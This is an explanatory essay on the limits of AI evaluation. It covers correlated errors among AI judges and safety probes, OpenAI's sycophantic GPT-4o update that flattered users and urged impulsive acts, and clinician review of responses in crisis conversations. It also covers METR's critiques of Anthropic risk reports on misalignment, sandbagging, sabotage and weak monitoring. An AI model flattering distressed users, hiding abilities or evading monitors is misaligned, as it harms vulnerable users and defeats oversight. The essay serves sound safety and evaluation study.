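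Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from using models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, although this is a common remedy. They tested 15 openly available models on simple factual claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's error rate mattered more than its family.

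The researchers also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that some shared errors exist. They asked models about pairs of claims where exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, both have made an error. This check can't detect consistent errors. For example, if two models both believed that the maintainer in the July 2026 test was simulated, they would say so however the question was put and would pass the check.

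The same problem can affect tests of very different monitors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its response would be unsafe. The best one ranked an unsafe response above a safe one about 98% of the time, but the labels that defined "unsafe" came from AI judges. When comparing a judge with the classifiers, the researchers left that judge's vote out of the labels, though they acknowledge that the remaining judges could still share its errors. In one scenario, the three judges on a separate panel agreed perfectly (kappa 1.0), but the researchers declined to treat this as independent evidence that the labels were right.

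## What deployed systems have shown

Experiments show that people's judgments can fail under test conditions, and AI companies' own accounts can show that similar failures happen in real products. But a few cases can't establish how common these failures are or whether a different format would have prevented them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

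OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release the sycophantic update. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These binary ratings record whether someone liked a response, which can differ from whether it was good for them. A person in a crisis may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages a reckless decision, and training then rewards that reply.

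OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. But OpenAI called its later explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of users. The case is consistent with the experiments on training for approval, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings.

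Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used the model. This user trial was a weak check because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained that way will probably earn more thumbs-up ratings whether or not it has improved.

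The warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new model and describe their impressions. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for some time. These written critiques were too vague for a colleague to check. If a tester had reported that the model praised an obviously bad plan, a colleague could have tested whether it praised other bad plans too.

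OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh favorable numbers against a few people's unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers were right this time, but that doesn't show that expert impressions are reliable in general. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and in its account it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they had similar doubts about every update, their doubts about this one were not evidence of a problem. We also don't know whether a more specific warning would have changed the decision.

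OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release. The sycophancy tests address a failure OpenAI already knows about, while the other changes could help with unfamiliar failures, but only if testers notice them and managers act on their reports.

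### Rare conversations about psychosis and suicide

Six months later, OpenAI published figures on users for whom a sycophantic model could be especially harmful. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of severe distress in their ChatGPT conversations, and how much an update to GPT-5 improved the responses they get. OpenAI released this update on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

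| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Sample size for clinicians' review | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Failure rate in automated tests, previous and updated GPT-5 | 73% → 8% | 23% → 9% | 50% → 3% |
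| Estimated reduction in faulty responses in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

Of the first two figures for suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Both shares are tiny, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring, and 0.15% of them is 750,000 people.

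Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one message in 10,000. In the earlier example, which had the same base rate, fewer than 1% of the annotators' flags were right. OpenAI likewise compares its task to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

Rarity also makes the estimates sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 20,000, false alarms would account for half of the 0.01%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly and that future figures may not be comparable with these. Its post doesn't give the share of flags that were correct or the share of real cases the system found.

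OpenAI avoided part of this problem by having psychiatrists and psychologists review responses to conversations chosen because they were difficult. Finding 677 messages with signs of psychosis or mania by random sampling would mean reading nearly seven million. A set of difficult cases gives clinicians enough examples to judge, and should reduce the tendency to miss rare things. But OpenAI notes that error rates on such a set don't represent ordinary use. The review also can't measure how many people in distress the company's system failed to detect.

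Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. How far this exceeds chance depends on the share of responses they judged undesirable, but the post reports only how much undesirable responses fell. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician judged half of the responses undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28, not much better than chance, if each judged 20% undesirable.

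Disagreement of this size can also make a real improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each clinician judges 15% of responses wrongly, at random and independently of the others. Two clinicians would then agree 74.5% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range. If the true share of undesired responses fell from 40% to 20%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of about a third instead of a half. This calculation doesn't apply if the clinicians disagree on principle, as some of the psychiatrists on the earlier panel did, because then there may be no single true share to measure.

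The automated tests suggest much larger improvements than the clinicians' judgments do, especially for psychosis and mania, where the tests found 89% fewer failures. The two results don't directly conflict, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. But the automated tests measure how well responses follow OpenAI's guides to good and bad behavior, which OpenAI also used to teach the model, so a mistake in the guides would affect both the model and its test. The clinicians could in principle notice such a mistake, although members of the same network also wrote ideal responses and advised OpenAI.

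Ordinary users are unlikely to notice improvements in such rare conversations. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This is useful evidence that the summaries didn't make ordinary conversations worse, but weak evidence about their benefits, because everyday chats rarely include the situations they are meant for.

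### METR's review of a low-risk claim

OpenAI's clinicians could review individual responses, but reviewers can't examine a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so judgments about catastrophic risk depend on a long chain of arguments. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models as of July. One section argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about is likely to be mitigated.

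The previous report, in February, had rated this risk "very low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes how the company also revised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed and so had not accounted for.

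METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed Anthropic's analysis of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

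If METR had given only a yes-or-no answer to whether the risk was low, it would have answered "yes", in full agreement with Anthropic. A numerical score could have hidden the same differences. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model that is capable of causing one and gets past the safeguards. Two imaginary reviewers might reach the same number in different ways:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
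|---|---|---|
| Model is misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| Model is capable enough, if misaligned | 50% | 1% |
| Safeguards fail, if it is both | 10% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if the next model is certainly capable enough | 0.2% | 10% |

Both reviewers would give the current model the same score. If the next model were certain to be capable enough, the first reviewer's score would double and the second's would rise a hundredfold. METR's reasoning resembles the second reviewer's, so its agreement with Anthropic about the July models gives little reassurance about more capable models.

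METR's doubt about the methods matters just as much. Suppose assessors rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the odds of high risk by only about a quarter. Later events may not settle the question either, because a 5% risk of catastrophe still leaves a 95% chance that no catastrophe happens.

METR had raised similar objections before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development (R&D). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It said it would probably have disagreed from the report alone.

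Part of Anthropic's evidence in February was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a small survey, that mistake can noticeably change the result, and a reader who saw only the final count couldn't have found it.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the August report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore probably have rated the monitoring too highly. Readers can learn about the problem from METR's review, but they can't judge how serious it is without the examples.

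METR also had limited information, since Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal report. They called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

Redactions had a larger effect on a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

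This assessment also shows that a threshold can hide how close a result is to crossing it. Anthropic considers a doubling of the pace of progress a possible warning sign of models that improve themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version put the speedup at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. Reporting only whether the pace has doubled gives the same answer for 1.97 as for 1.1. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

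In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that how much faster employees work differs from how fast the company's models improve. Most of the METR team thought that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

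*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, points out that readers who see only an overall verdict can't tell a careful investigation from a poor one, so companies could choose friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out to protect companies' secrets.

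Written reasons are still useful when some of the evidence is missing. Readers of METR's October review can't inspect the withheld examples, but they know that METR agreed mainly because of the July models' limits. They can therefore tell that the conclusion needs to be rechecked whenever Anthropic builds a more capable model.
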